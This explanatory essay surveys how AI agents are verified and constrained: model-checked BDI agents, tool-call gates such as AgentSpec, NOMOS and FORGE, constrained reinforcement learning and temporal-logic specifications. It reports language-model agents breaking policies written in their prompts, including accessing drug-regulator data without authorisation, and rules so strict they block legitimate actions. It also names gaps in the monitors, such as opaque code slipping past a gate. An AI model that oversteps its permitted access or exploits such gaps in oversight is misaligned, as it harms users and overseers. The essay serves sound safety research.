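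In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) prove that an agent always believes that nothing bad is happening, written $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\text{bad}$, where $\mathbf{B}$ means "the agent believes". Proving that nothing bad ever happens, $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{bad}$, requires a model of the physical world. The model checker feeds the program every combination of sensor reports and examines its choices. The result concerns the agent's decisions, so engineers need further assumptions to turn it into a claim about the world. For example, the proof that a simulated robot searching rubble will find a survivor assumes that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still.

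In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues apply the method to an unmanned aircraft. An intruder approaches head-on, and the aircraft turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent has no plans left that comply with the rules, so it requests more from an external planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and each concern has a rank, with higher numbers for worse violations.

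| Plan | Concerns it might violate, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | the rule to turn right (2) |
| Return to base | avoiding other aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | the 500-foot rule (2), avoiding objects on the ground (3), avoiding other aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. If the intruder matches that turn too, it returns to base, because an emergency landing carries the same worst risk and two others besides. The researchers proved four properties of the program, one for each concern. For objects on the ground the property is

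$$\mathbf{G}\big(\mathbf{B}\,\text{concern}(\text{ground}) \rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,\text{others-violate}(\text{ground}, \text{aircraft})\big).$$

Whenever the agent believes its chosen plan risks hitting something on the ground, it also believes every other untried plan risks either that or a collision with an aircraft. The model checker covered every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and explored 54 states.

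The agent may violate any of these concerns, so they are not hard constraints, but the proof establishes that it does so only when the alternatives are at least as bad. A program given only the action "turn left" could not check this, because whether the turn was justified depends on the plans the agent rejected. A checker can use this agent's list of those plans, but an opaque agent has no such list.

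The proof takes the ranks as given, and the researchers say that people outside the agent must construct them. In another of the paper's scenarios, an aircraft with failed brakes can swerve left into runway lights, swerve right towards a member of staff, or roll on towards a crewed aircraft. The text gives a collision with the crewed aircraft rank 4, the worst, but the printed code reverses the whole ranking and gives it rank 1. Under the paper's definition, the reversed ranks would make rolling on the best choice. The agent in the paper turned left, so the mistake is probably only in the printed listing. If an engineer derived the properties to be proved from the reversed ranks, the proof could succeed even though the aircraft would roll into another one. Writing the properties separately, from the intended order, would make the proof fail and reveal the mistake.

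Readable rules can also go wrong in ways that careful readers miss. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that did not evacuate its occupants during a fire at night. Its program applied the principle of double effect, under which a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. The developers had given a value of −1 to having the lights on, because this uses electricity, and 10 to people being safe. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the lights were a means to the evacuation, and the program ruled it out. If the same numbers had been rewards to add up, evacuating would have scored 9, but under the prohibition the −1 was enough to block it.

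Dennis and Fisher conclude that it is not enough for the people affected to read and approve such rules. They recommend also checking the program against specific scenarios, such as whether it always evacuates in a fire, regardless of other conditions. Each scenario is a second statement of what people want, written separately from the rules.

A program that provably follows the right priorities can still produce a poor outcome. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified a program that filters a robot's actions in a small simulated grid with a hole in the middle and two simulated humans who may walk into it. The filter selects an action that it predicts will let a human fall only if it predicts the same for every other action. One of the humans still falls into the hole 71.8% of the time. Because the filter predicts the results of only one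 action at a time, it allows the robot to start by moving to a far corner, which harms nobody but leaves the hole between the robot and that human. The backward calculation used to build a shield is meant to detect such moves.

### AgentSpec: trigger, predicate, enforcement

Many of today's agents are language models that act by calling tools, such as a payment service or a program that runs Python code. Their weights are unreadable, but each tool call has a name and arguments in a fixed format, so a program can check the call before it runs.

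Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing such checks. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to send \$100 to Bob, who is the user's son, although the agent might one day pay another Bob. The rule is:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The *trigger* is the event that activates the rule, here a transfer the agent is about to make. Rules can also respond to a change in the surroundings or the end of a task. *Check* lists predicates, all of which must hold for the rule to apply. The exclamation mark means "not", so this rule applies when the recipient is not a family member. *Enforce* specifies what happens when the rule applies, and here the user must approve the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out an action chosen in advance, or prompt the language model to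 reconsider, although this last option leaves the outcome to the model.

The five lines are easy to read, but their effect depends on the predicate, which someone has to code separately. If it compares only first names, it will accept the wrong Bob. AgentSpec also has no environment model. It checks the proposed action and the history so far, which is enough when not acting is always safe, as with a bank transfer.

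The researchers tested human-written rules in three domains. They then had OpenAI's o1, a leading language model at the time, write rules for the same domains.

| Domain | Test | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 25 kinds of risky program, 30 prompts each | caught over 90% of risky runs | caught 87.26% |
| Household robot | ten kinds of hazard | stopped every hazardous task | caught 95.56% |
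| Driving | eight scenarios in which the car broke the law or got stuck | succeeded in all eight | succeeded in five |

The figure of over 90% for code holds only if two of the 25 categories are excluded, because the agent's programs in those two did not contain the flaw that the prompt had asked for. Across all 25 categories, the agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those runs, or 79%. Without the two categories, the share is 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 to run because they judged them harmless. For the robot, the rules slightly reduced the share of safe tasks completed, from 59% to 54%.

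Some of the model's rules were too narrow and others were too broad. Some covered only the sensitive files named in its examples and missed similar ones. A rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. The human-written rule lists the things that may get wet and forbids pouring onto anything else, and this rule alone prevented 96 risky scenarios. In driving, the model's rule made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, while the human-written rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. In each case, the model's rule was close to the requirement but missed part of its purpose, much as people's rules do when they write objectives.

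### Compiling a written policy

Companies usually already have policies in ordinary language, but turning them into rules takes work. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, note that with hand-written rules the bottleneck moves "from the model to the policy engineer". Their compiler, also called NOMOS, automates much of this work. It splits the policy into clauses, and a language model translates each clause into candidate rules using a fixed vocabulary of predicates. An ordinary program then checks the candidates. The rules that pass form a gate between the agent and its tools, which runs without a language model. The gate takes its facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims.

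A rule can forbid a call while a predicate is true, or block the call until a predicate becomes true. The two forms differ when information is missing. If nobody has recorded whether a customer agreed to a change, a rule that forbids changes after a refusal lets the call through, while a rule that requires agreement blocks it. The compiler therefore favours requirements for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

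The candidate rules contained errors that no human clerk would make. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the authentication tools, until the user was authenticated, so no conversation could start. Structural faults like this appeared in 29 of 79 candidates for an airline's policy and 7 of 53 for a retailer's. After repairs, rejections and the merging of duplicates, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the retailer. A much larger language model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

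Other errors leave the structure intact. A telephone company's policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found this error by replaying old conversations. In those where the agent had succeeded, the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests. Replay works well for finding rules that block too much, because they interfere with ordinary business, but it misses rules that block too little because it counts only refusals.

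On the benchmark tasks, the compiled rules did not perform significantly worse than 16 rules written by hand, but the sample was too small to show that the two sets are equally good. People still had to write the vocabulary of 34 predicates across three domains, and tables listing which tools can make each predicate true and which arguments it reads. The automatic checks do not establish that a predicate means the same as the clause it represents.

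### Enforced rules and stated rules

A company can also put its policy in the agent's prompt or train the model to follow it. Both make a forbidden action less likely, but the tool still runs whatever call the model makes. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. It accepts such rules as guidance for the model but advises against relying on them wherever a firm mechanism is possible.

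Yu and colleagues measured how often an agent breaks rules that its prompt contains. They used τ²-bench, a test in which an agent must follow a written policy when simulated customers ask it to change bookings or orders. With the policy only in the prompt, 66.3% of the agent's state-changing calls broke the airline's policy and 30.8% broke the retailer's. With the gate enforcing compiled rules, the rates fell to 2.6% for the airline and 6.9% for the retailer. The remaining violations were calls that the compiled rules permitted but a separate reference version of the policy did not. The 66.3% depends on a strict reading of the clause about customer confirmation, and a looser reading gives 36.8%. The number of changes the airline agent made also fell with the gate, from 353 to 116.

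The agent in that experiment was an open model with 26 billion parameters, much weaker than the leading systems, which may well follow a prompt more closely. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested three stronger models on the same benchmark: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All three had the policy in their prompt. When the researchers also enforced it with their monitor, FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. In a separate multi-agent system for studying drug side effects, agents given the rules only in their prompts accessed US drug-regulator data without authorisation 40 times in 15 trials. With enforcement, they never did so and still answered correctly in every trial.

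Blocking actions can help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a forbidden change can corrupt a customer's record so badly that the agent can no longer complete the task. Yu and colleagues report that four hand-written gates raised one small model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. The benefit is not reliable, however, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from similar gates on τ²-bench. The case for enforcement is stronger on compliance than on task success, because a working gate stops every call that its rules forbid.

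For this guarantee to hold, Palumbo and colleagues require that every relevant action pass through the monitor and that the recorded facts match what happened. They also assume that the policy expresses what the user wants, and state that the monitor will permit any unsafe action the policy permits.

### Readable actions or a readable agent

To guarantee that an agent never takes a forbidden action, engineers need to be able to read its actions, but not its reasoning. If they also record the history, they can enforce rules about what led to an action. FORGE tracks which messages and tool results may have influenced each action, so a rule can require that a protected call have an approval somewhere in its history. Palumbo and colleagues treat the agent itself as a black box.

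Some actions are easier to check than others. "Pour" has a target that a predicate can look up in a list. A gate also treats a Python program as a single action, but the program can do almost anything, and its effects may be hard to see in the text. The gate can therefore enforce its rules perfectly and still miss most of what they were meant to cover. In one category of subtly insecure programs, the rules of Wang and colleagues flagged only 3 of 25.

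Shields can also look ahead without inspecting the agent, because they have a model of the environment. AgentSpec, NOMOS and FORGE have no such model, so they can forbid a particular call but cannot establish that a permitted call won't lead to a situation where every remaining option is bad.

Engineers need to be able to read an agent's program to guarantee what it will eventually do and why. An agent that does nothing satisfies any set of prohibitions, so a gate that only blocks actions cannot ensure that a search robot searches. Dennis and colleagues proved that if their search robot never detects a person, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square of its grid. They could prove this because they had the program's plans and could explore every run. The same access made it possible to prove that an aircraft breaks a rule only when its other plans are at least as bad. Such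 proofs are available for small programs written by people in a suitable language. For language models, which now carry out most agent tasks, engineers can only get guarantees about actions.

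## How an error in a constraint differs from an error in an objective

A shield or a gate enforces whatever rule people give it, including a wrong one. The question is whether a wrong rule does less damage than a wrong objective, or is easier to find. The best evidence that constraints only move the risk of misspecification from the objective to the rule comes from caps on expected cost, because such a cap behaves much like a penalty, which is part of the objective.

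### The price inside a cap

*Constrained Markov decision process* is the formal name for a decision process with caps on one or more expected costs, such as the average number of moves onto the top step. Suppose a delivery agent chooses between two routes. The fast one earns 10 points and has a 0.20 probability of an accident, and the slow one earns 6 points with a probability of 0.01. The company caps the average risk at 0.05 per trip. Always driving fast breaks the cap, and always driving slowly leaves most of it unused, so the best policy is to choose at random. If $p$ is the probability of taking the fast route,

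$$0.20\,p + 0.01\,(1-p) = 0.05, \qquad p = \frac{0.04}{0.19} \approx 0.21.$$

The agent drives fast on about 21% of trips and earns 6.84 points on average. Random choice is common in such problems. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) cites Eitan Altman's result that when the states and actions are finite and the caps can be met, some optimal policy stays the same over time, but it may have to choose actions at random.

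The *Lagrangian* replaces the cap, $d$, with a price $\lambda \ge 0$ for each unit of cost:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the agent maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The fast route is then worth $10 - 0.20\lambda$ and the slow one $6 - 0.01\lambda$. They are equal when $\lambda = 4/0.19$, or about 21. The agent always takes the fast route when $\lambda$ is below this value and never takes it when $\lambda$ is above it. This value is also the rate at which reward increases as the cap is raised, so raising the cap by 0.01 would earn the company about 0.21 more points per trip. By setting the cap at 0.05, the company has in effect valued an accident at 21 points, whether or not anyone there thought about it, so the cap is bad if that valuation is bad.

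An algorithm can find this price without help. It raises $\lambda$ while the cost is above the cap and lowers it while the cost is below, in steps whose size depends on a constant $\alpha$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(V_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

With $\lambda$ at zero, the agent always drives fast. This exceeds the cap by 0.15, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 21, the agent switches to the slow route, which is 0.04 below the cap, and $\lambda$ starts to fall. The rises and falls balance when the agent spends 0.04/(0.04 + 0.15), or 21%, of its time on the fast route. Its long-run average then equals the cap, but at any given moment its policy is either to always drive fast or to always drive slowly.

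Caps and penalties are not fully equivalent. At a penalty of exactly 4/0.19, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so even the correct penalty does not determine which mixture the agent uses. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places. From the base, an agent must move to one of two sites, and from a site it can stay or return. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much as possible at the base. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem. But if both sites earn less than the base, the agent spends half its time at the base, and if one site earns the most, the agent stays there. If all three earn the same, every policy is optimal. No fixed set of rewards singles out the right behaviour, so the researchers have the agent keep adjusting the rewards after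 training. The reward for each site then reflects how far the agent has fallen behind on the time required there.

### What a wrong number does

People can get a cap wrong as easily as a penalty, but the mistakes have different effects. For the two routes they are:

| What the designers write | Trips on the fast route | Average risk per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 0.05 | 21% | 0.05 |
| Cap of 0.06 | 26% | 0.06 |
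| Cap of 0.5 | 100% | 0.20 |
| Penalty of 20 per accident | 100% | 0.20 |
| Penalty of 22 per accident | 0% | 0.01 |
| Block on any trip with a risk above 0.05 | 0% | 0.01 |
| Block on any trip with a risk above 0.5 | 100% | 0.20 |

When the cap is between 0.01 and 0.20, the risk equals the cap, so a cap that is 20% too high makes the risk 20% too high. With a penalty, the risk jumps abruptly, so lowering the penalty from 22 to 20 multiplies the risk by twenty. A misplaced decimal point in the cap still does as much damage as the wrong penalty.

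Suppose instead that the company sets the cap at 0.005. Neither route meets it, so the penalty for an accident rises without limit. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, points out that a penalty that never stops growing often means the constraint is impossible to satisfy. A wrong objective gives no comparable warning, because the agent can maximise it like any other.

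The cap also limits risk when the reward is wrong. Suppose a manager raises the reward for the fast route from 10 to 14. The break-even penalty doubles to 42, so an agent with a penalty of 22 switches from the slow route to the fast one, and the risk rises from 0.01 to 0.20. Under the cap, the agent still takes the fast route on 21% of trips, and the risk stays at 0.05. Designers therefore have to revise a penalty when the objective changes, but not a cap.

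A block applies the limit to each trip separately. With a threshold of 0.05, it removes the fast route, whatever the reward. Any threshold from 0.01 to just below 0.20 would produce the same behavior, so many errors in it are harmless, but at 0.20 the fast route becomes available on every trip. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) explains that an infinite penalty on every run that breaks a limit works as a hard limit, because it leaves only policies that never produce such a run. Designers who use an infinite penalty don't have to estimate its size, but they must choose what it applies to. If they apply it to accidents, the agent can take neither route, because even the slow one has a 1% risk.

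### Frequencies in place of weights

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether designers of video-game characters should state limits rather than set penalties. Their agent had to walk to a goal in a small arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time.

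The researchers first tried penalties, testing seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and training a new agent for every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents met it and many also reached the goal reliably. With the lava requirement added, two of 49 agents met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of 343 did. Agents ignored the requirements when the weights were too low and neglected the goal when they were too high.

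Next, the researchers gave the algorithm the percentages themselves. For each unwanted behavior, a time step counted as 1 if the agent did it and 0 otherwise, so the average was the share of time the agent spent doing it. A cap of 0.01 on lava meant at most 1% of the time. The algorithm found the penalty weights by raising and lowering them, as in the delivery example, but it also rescaled them so that they and the weight on the main reward always added up to one. Without this rescaling, the penalty weight for a requirement that takes long to satisfy can grow so large that learning collapses. The researchers demonstrated this by temporarily forbidding the agent to touch the ground.

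When the researchers imposed one requirement at a time, the agent met it and reached the goal. When they imposed five together, adding a speed limit and a limit on time spent off the ground, the agent met all five but failed at its task. The requirements were compatible with the task, because an agent satisfied all six constraints once the researchers added one requiring it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. Before that, the algorithm had settled on a trivial behaviour that broke no rule, and it could hardly improve without temporarily breaking one. The method also worked in a much larger game world with four behavioural constraints and a required success rate of 80%, although training took up to 50 million steps.

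The algorithm still uses penalties, but it sets their size itself, so a designer can ask for "lava at most 1% of the time" without knowing how large the penalty for lava should be. The experiment does not test whether 1% was the right figure, since the researchers scored the agents against the same percentages they had written. These limits also apply only on average, so a rule to protect people from burns would have to block the dangerous actions outright.

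Ramirez and colleagues found a similar advantage in a task without an agent. A program that sorted examples into two classes had to assign the first class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target, though they note that a finer search might have found one that did. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for adjusting the penalty weight automatically, 15 hit the target. The resulting program was 84% accurate, against 74% for the fixed-penalty program that came closest to the target.

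### Specifications for guaranteed safe AI

Route risks and lava are easy to measure, but *guaranteed safe AI*, a family of proposals, would use constraints on far more general systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Russell (2024), describes three components. A world model predicts what the system's actions may lead to, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. Formally, the specification gives every combination of a policy and a world model a score from 0 to 1, and the verifier has to show that the system's score lies in a permitted range. The system can be opaque. Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models, but the specification raises difficulties even if the model is perfect.

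Supporters of the framework reply to these critics that forbidding certain regions of the state space is easier than specifying human preferences. An objective has to rank every pair of outcomes the agent might choose between, and usually has to specify how much better one is. A boundary only sorts outcomes into permitted and forbidden. Ten outcomes can be ranked in 3,628,800 orders, but there are only 1,024 ways to sort them into permitted and forbidden. The designers can then state the task separately, as a goal to reach without entering a forbidden region.

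Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to fully satisfy its specification, so that there is nothing left to optimise. An agent can keep seeking a higher score, but once it is outside the forbidden region, it gains nothing by moving further away.

This helps less than it seems to, because the objective still pushes the agent towards the boundary wherever the best rewards lie on the other side. The delivery agent, for example, uses up its entire cap. Even a small error in the boundary will matter if it is beside a large reward, though an error where the agent has no reason to go may never matter. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but fail once a system optimises against it, so a specification for a strong planner may need to be highly accurate.

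Such a boundary is easier or harder to write depending on what it forbids. The paper ranks specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything humans might want in every context). Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3, and engineers already write them for drones, medical devices and other machines. One of the paper's examples of a valuable task with a simple specification is building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A chatbot that never gives harmful advice is much harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Critics ask how anyone would write a rule against exploiting human psychology.

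Under one candidate definition in an appendix to the paper, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome whose utility is below a default level and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a care robot lets a patient's lunch go cold. The cold lunch has a utility of 0.5, and the robot could have served a hot one with a utility of 0.8. The robot has harmed the patient if the default is 0.6, but not if it is 0.4.

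To apply this definition, people have to assign a utility to each outcome and choose a default for each context. Specifying an objective requires the same kind of judgement, so a constraint against harm reintroduces the original problem. A ban on a fixed list of DNA sequences avoids this once someone has decided what belongs on the list, because the synthesiser can check the list without any information about what people value. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition "just a starting point".

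They also suggest that designers who doubt their specification could use several, or a probability distribution over many. Suppose the designers of a household robot are unsure how far it must stay from a toddler, and assign a probability of 20% to 0.5 metres, 50% to 1 metre and 30% to 2 metres. A path that passes at 1.5 metres breaks only the strictest rule, so it has a 30% chance of being unacceptable. If the designers tolerate at most a 5% chance, the robot has to find another path. This protects the toddler when the designers are unsure which of the three distances is right, but not from a hazard nobody considered, such as a hot pan left within reach.

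### Erring on the safe side

Designers who are unsure where a boundary belongs can deliberately make it too strict. Lowering the delivery agent's cap from 0.05 to 0.03 reduces the agent's points per trip by 0.42 but leaves a margin in case the roads are more dangerous than the company thinks. Dalrymple and colleagues describe "conservative" specifications, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary for it, such as a requirement that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world.

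Designers can also deliberately set a penalty higher than they think necessary, but the size needed depends on the rewards. The penalty of 22 kept the delivery agent off the fast route only until the manager raised the reward. An objective as a whole has no direction in which designers can safely err. If the designers of the tidying robot are unsure whether people care more about clear floors or about finding their toys, giving either one more weight may make things worse.

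Making a constraint stricter works as a precaution only when people know which direction is safe. Keeping further away from a toddler is nearly always safer, and so is lowering the maximum radiation dose, until the treatment stops working. In other cases, the stricter rule causes the harm. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that applied a prohibition so strictly that it would not turn on the lights to let people escape a fire.

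### Mistakes that leave a trace

Every violation of a safety property shows up in a finite record. If the water tank overflows, an engineer can tell from the log alone that the system broke its rule. The tidying robot's log, by contrast, records each toy under the bed as a success.

This advantage applies only to the rule as written. If the payment rule accepts the wrong Bob, the log will still record the payment as going to a family member. With a perfect shield, the log never shows violations, whether the rule is right or wrong. To find a wrong rule, someone has to compare the system's behaviour with something other than that rule. Yu and colleagues did this when they replayed old customer conversations and found a reversed billing rule. People can find a wrong objective in the same way.

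Caps on averages lack even the first advantage, because no finite record can prove that an agent has broken one. If the cap is an accident risk of 0.05 per trip, an agent exactly at the cap will still have three or more accidents in twenty trips about 8% of the time. Three accidents are grounds for suspicion, and more trips would give a more confident answer but also cause more accidents. Dalrymple and colleagues say they use "safety" in a broader sense than formal methods do, and their framework includes probabilistic specifications like this one. For these, the case for constraints has to rest on a proof made in advance, because failures appear in the record only after they happen.

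### Reading a rule apart from the task

A constraint states a limit that people can read and dispute without working through the rest of the objective. A penalty only implies a limit, which can be very different from what anyone would accept. If a car earns 10 points for arriving, loses 20 for crashing and gets nothing for staying parked, the reward favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in three ends in a crash. To lower that threshold to one trip in a million, the designers would need a penalty of about 10 million points.

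*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies this calculation to published research in which cars learned to drive by trial and error. Of the nine reward functions with enough information for the calculation, seven gave a higher score to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. The other two scored parking higher, but even the stricter one would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. A low crash penalty may help early in training, because an agent with a severe one can learn to stay parked. To address this, the paper recommends that designers state the true penalty separately and raise the training penalty towards it as the driving improves.

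If the researchers had written a cap on crashes per kilometre, any reader could have objected to the number. Ramirez and colleagues treat this as a question of accountability. A stated limit is a claim that other people can check, and anyone who relaxes it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that regulators and the public will be able to debate specifications in this way, and say that collective deliberation should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable.

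People can also amend a limit without rewriting the reward, though the change may affect the task, as it did when Roy and colleagues imposed five requirements at once. A learned system that meets a limit on its training data may violate it on new data, and Ramirez and colleagues say penalties share this weakness. They recommend constraints only for non-negotiable requirements. When people want less of something but have no particular threshold in mind, a cap forces them to invent one, so a penalty may describe what they want more accurately.

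## Turning an intention into a formal rule

A limit of 5% means the same in a formal rule as in conversation, so people can dispute it. Most rules also contain words such as "if", "until" and "unless". Before a program can compute a shield, designers have to translate these words into a temporal logic formula, which settles several details that an English sentence leaves open.

### One sentence, six formulas

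The owner of a robot lawnmower tells its designers, "If a child comes onto the lawn, the blade must stop." The designers have three predicates: "child" (a child is on the lawn), "off" (the blade is off) and "restart" (someone presses the restart button). Suppose a child runs across the lawn and does not come back, and nobody presses the button:

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child on the lawn | no | yes | no | no |
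| Blade | on | on | off | on |

Whether the mower has obeyed depends on the formula.

| Formula | Meaning | This run |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{child} \rightarrow \text{off}$ | if a child is there in the first second, the blade is off in that second | obeys |
| $\mathbf{G}(\text{child} \rightarrow \text{off})$ | the blade is off in every second when a child is there | breaks the rule at second 2 |
| $\mathbf{G}(\text{child} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{off})$ | the blade is off one second later | obeys |
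| $\mathbf{G}(\text{child} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{off})$ | the blade is off at some point, then or later | obeys |
| $\mathbf{G}(\text{child} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\text{off})$ | the blade is off one second later and for ever after | breaks the rule at second 4 |
| $\mathbf{G}(\text{child} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(\text{off}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{restart}))$ | the blade is off from the next second until someone presses the button | breaks the rule at second 4 |

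The first formula lacks a $\mathbf{G}$, so it covers only the first second of the mower's operation. The second is impossible to guarantee if the real blade takes a second to stop. The fourth sets no deadline, so it isn't a safety property. The third and fifth are easy to confuse in English ("the blade is then off", "the blade then stays off"). The third lets the mower restart beside a child who has just stepped off the grass, while the fifth keeps the blade off permanently after someone first steps onto it.

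The last formula is closest to what the owner probably wants, but "until" in this logic requires that someone eventually press the button, and the mower cannot make anyone do so. The designers need the weaker operator $\mathbf{W}$, which also allows the blade to stay off forever.

Exceptions add another choice. Suppose the owner says the rule should not apply while someone is holding the handle. The designers could write either of these:

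$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}\big((\text{child} \wedge \neg\text{held}) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(\text{off}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{restart})\big)\\
&\mathbf{G}\big(\text{child} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}((\text{off} \vee \text{held})\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{restart})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

A child might cross the lawn while a gardener is holding the mower, and the gardener might let go two seconds later with the blade still running. The first formula permits this and the second forbids it. The owner's sentence doesn't specify which is right, so the designers have to ask or decide themselves. Someone writing a penalty for the mower would also have to decide when it starts, when it ends and who is exempt, as well as how large it should be.

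### How often people get it wrong

The first study of how people misread this logic began after a speaker made a mistake while introducing it in a talk on robot planning, and only two members of the audience noticed. The two and their colleagues then ran the study, *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022), which tested students on a university logic course and researchers, mostly in formal methods, who had used the logic before. The questions were short, and most were about a panel with three coloured lights.

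| Share of wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students reasoning aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explaining a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a $\mathbf{G}$, as in the first lawnmower formula. Some students assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula mentions a change. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought that "until" allows the second event to never happen, the same mistake as in the last lawnmower formula.

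These percentages do not measure how often engineers make such mistakes at work. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had caused trouble in an earlier round with 90 other students. They also asked students to check only the grammar of their formulas, although software could have tested the meaning too. Still, the researchers who took part got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong, and the sentences were much simpler than most safety rules.

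Since people read formulas better than they write them, a second reader might catch many mistakes. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023, *STL*) tested a task closer to a safety review. They used signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time intervals, so a formula can require a speed to stay below some limit between two times. Their 62 participants, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, each saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag, along with a formula that restricted the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

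On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the formulas in the pool guaranteed a win, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to accept the formulas they read, so they were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Accepting an invalid formula is the more dangerous error in a safety review, because the reader approves a rule that allows the harm. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher. Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

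Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described formal specifications as interpretable, and none had tested this on anyone but its own authors. This weakens the argument that people can check a constraint by reading it. They can probably check "at most 5% of trips" this way, but the argument is much weaker for a rule with several nested conditions.

### Translation by language models

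Designers can also give the sentence to a language model. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a system that splits each sentence into a hierarchy of parts before writing the formula. On three academic benchmarks, it reproduced the reference formula exactly in 94.5% to 96.7% of cases, far better than the students. But those formulas are short and use placeholders instead of real predicates, so the system was not tested on identifying what "on the lawn" refers to. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) tests this step, called grounding, which means matching a phrase to a condition on the state of the world. It also checks each translation against example runs that should obey or break the rule. Accuracy fell severely when the systems had to do the grounding.

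Work from 2026 focuses on small models that companies can run cheaply or on their own machines. *LTLGuard* (2026) gives such models a few relevant examples and restricts their output to valid formulas, which helped most with models that were weak in temporal logic. Some of the remaining mismatches came from ambiguous requirements. Greenman and colleagues had the same problem with the sentence "Blue will turn on". They meant that the blue light is on now or later, but some students reasonably wrote that it must first be off. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tests a model on 15 requirements with hand-written reference formulas and has it explain each formula it produces in English. This gives the reviewer the easier task of reading, though the explanation only helps if it matches the formula.

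The leading models of late 2026 probably make fewer mistakes than these small ones. But the owner's sentence doesn't specify whether the mower may restart by itself, so no model can infer the answer from it, and a good model would prompt the owner for it.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds, so it works like a shield with a single rule. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. An interlock had delayed the braking, even though it worked as its designers had specified.

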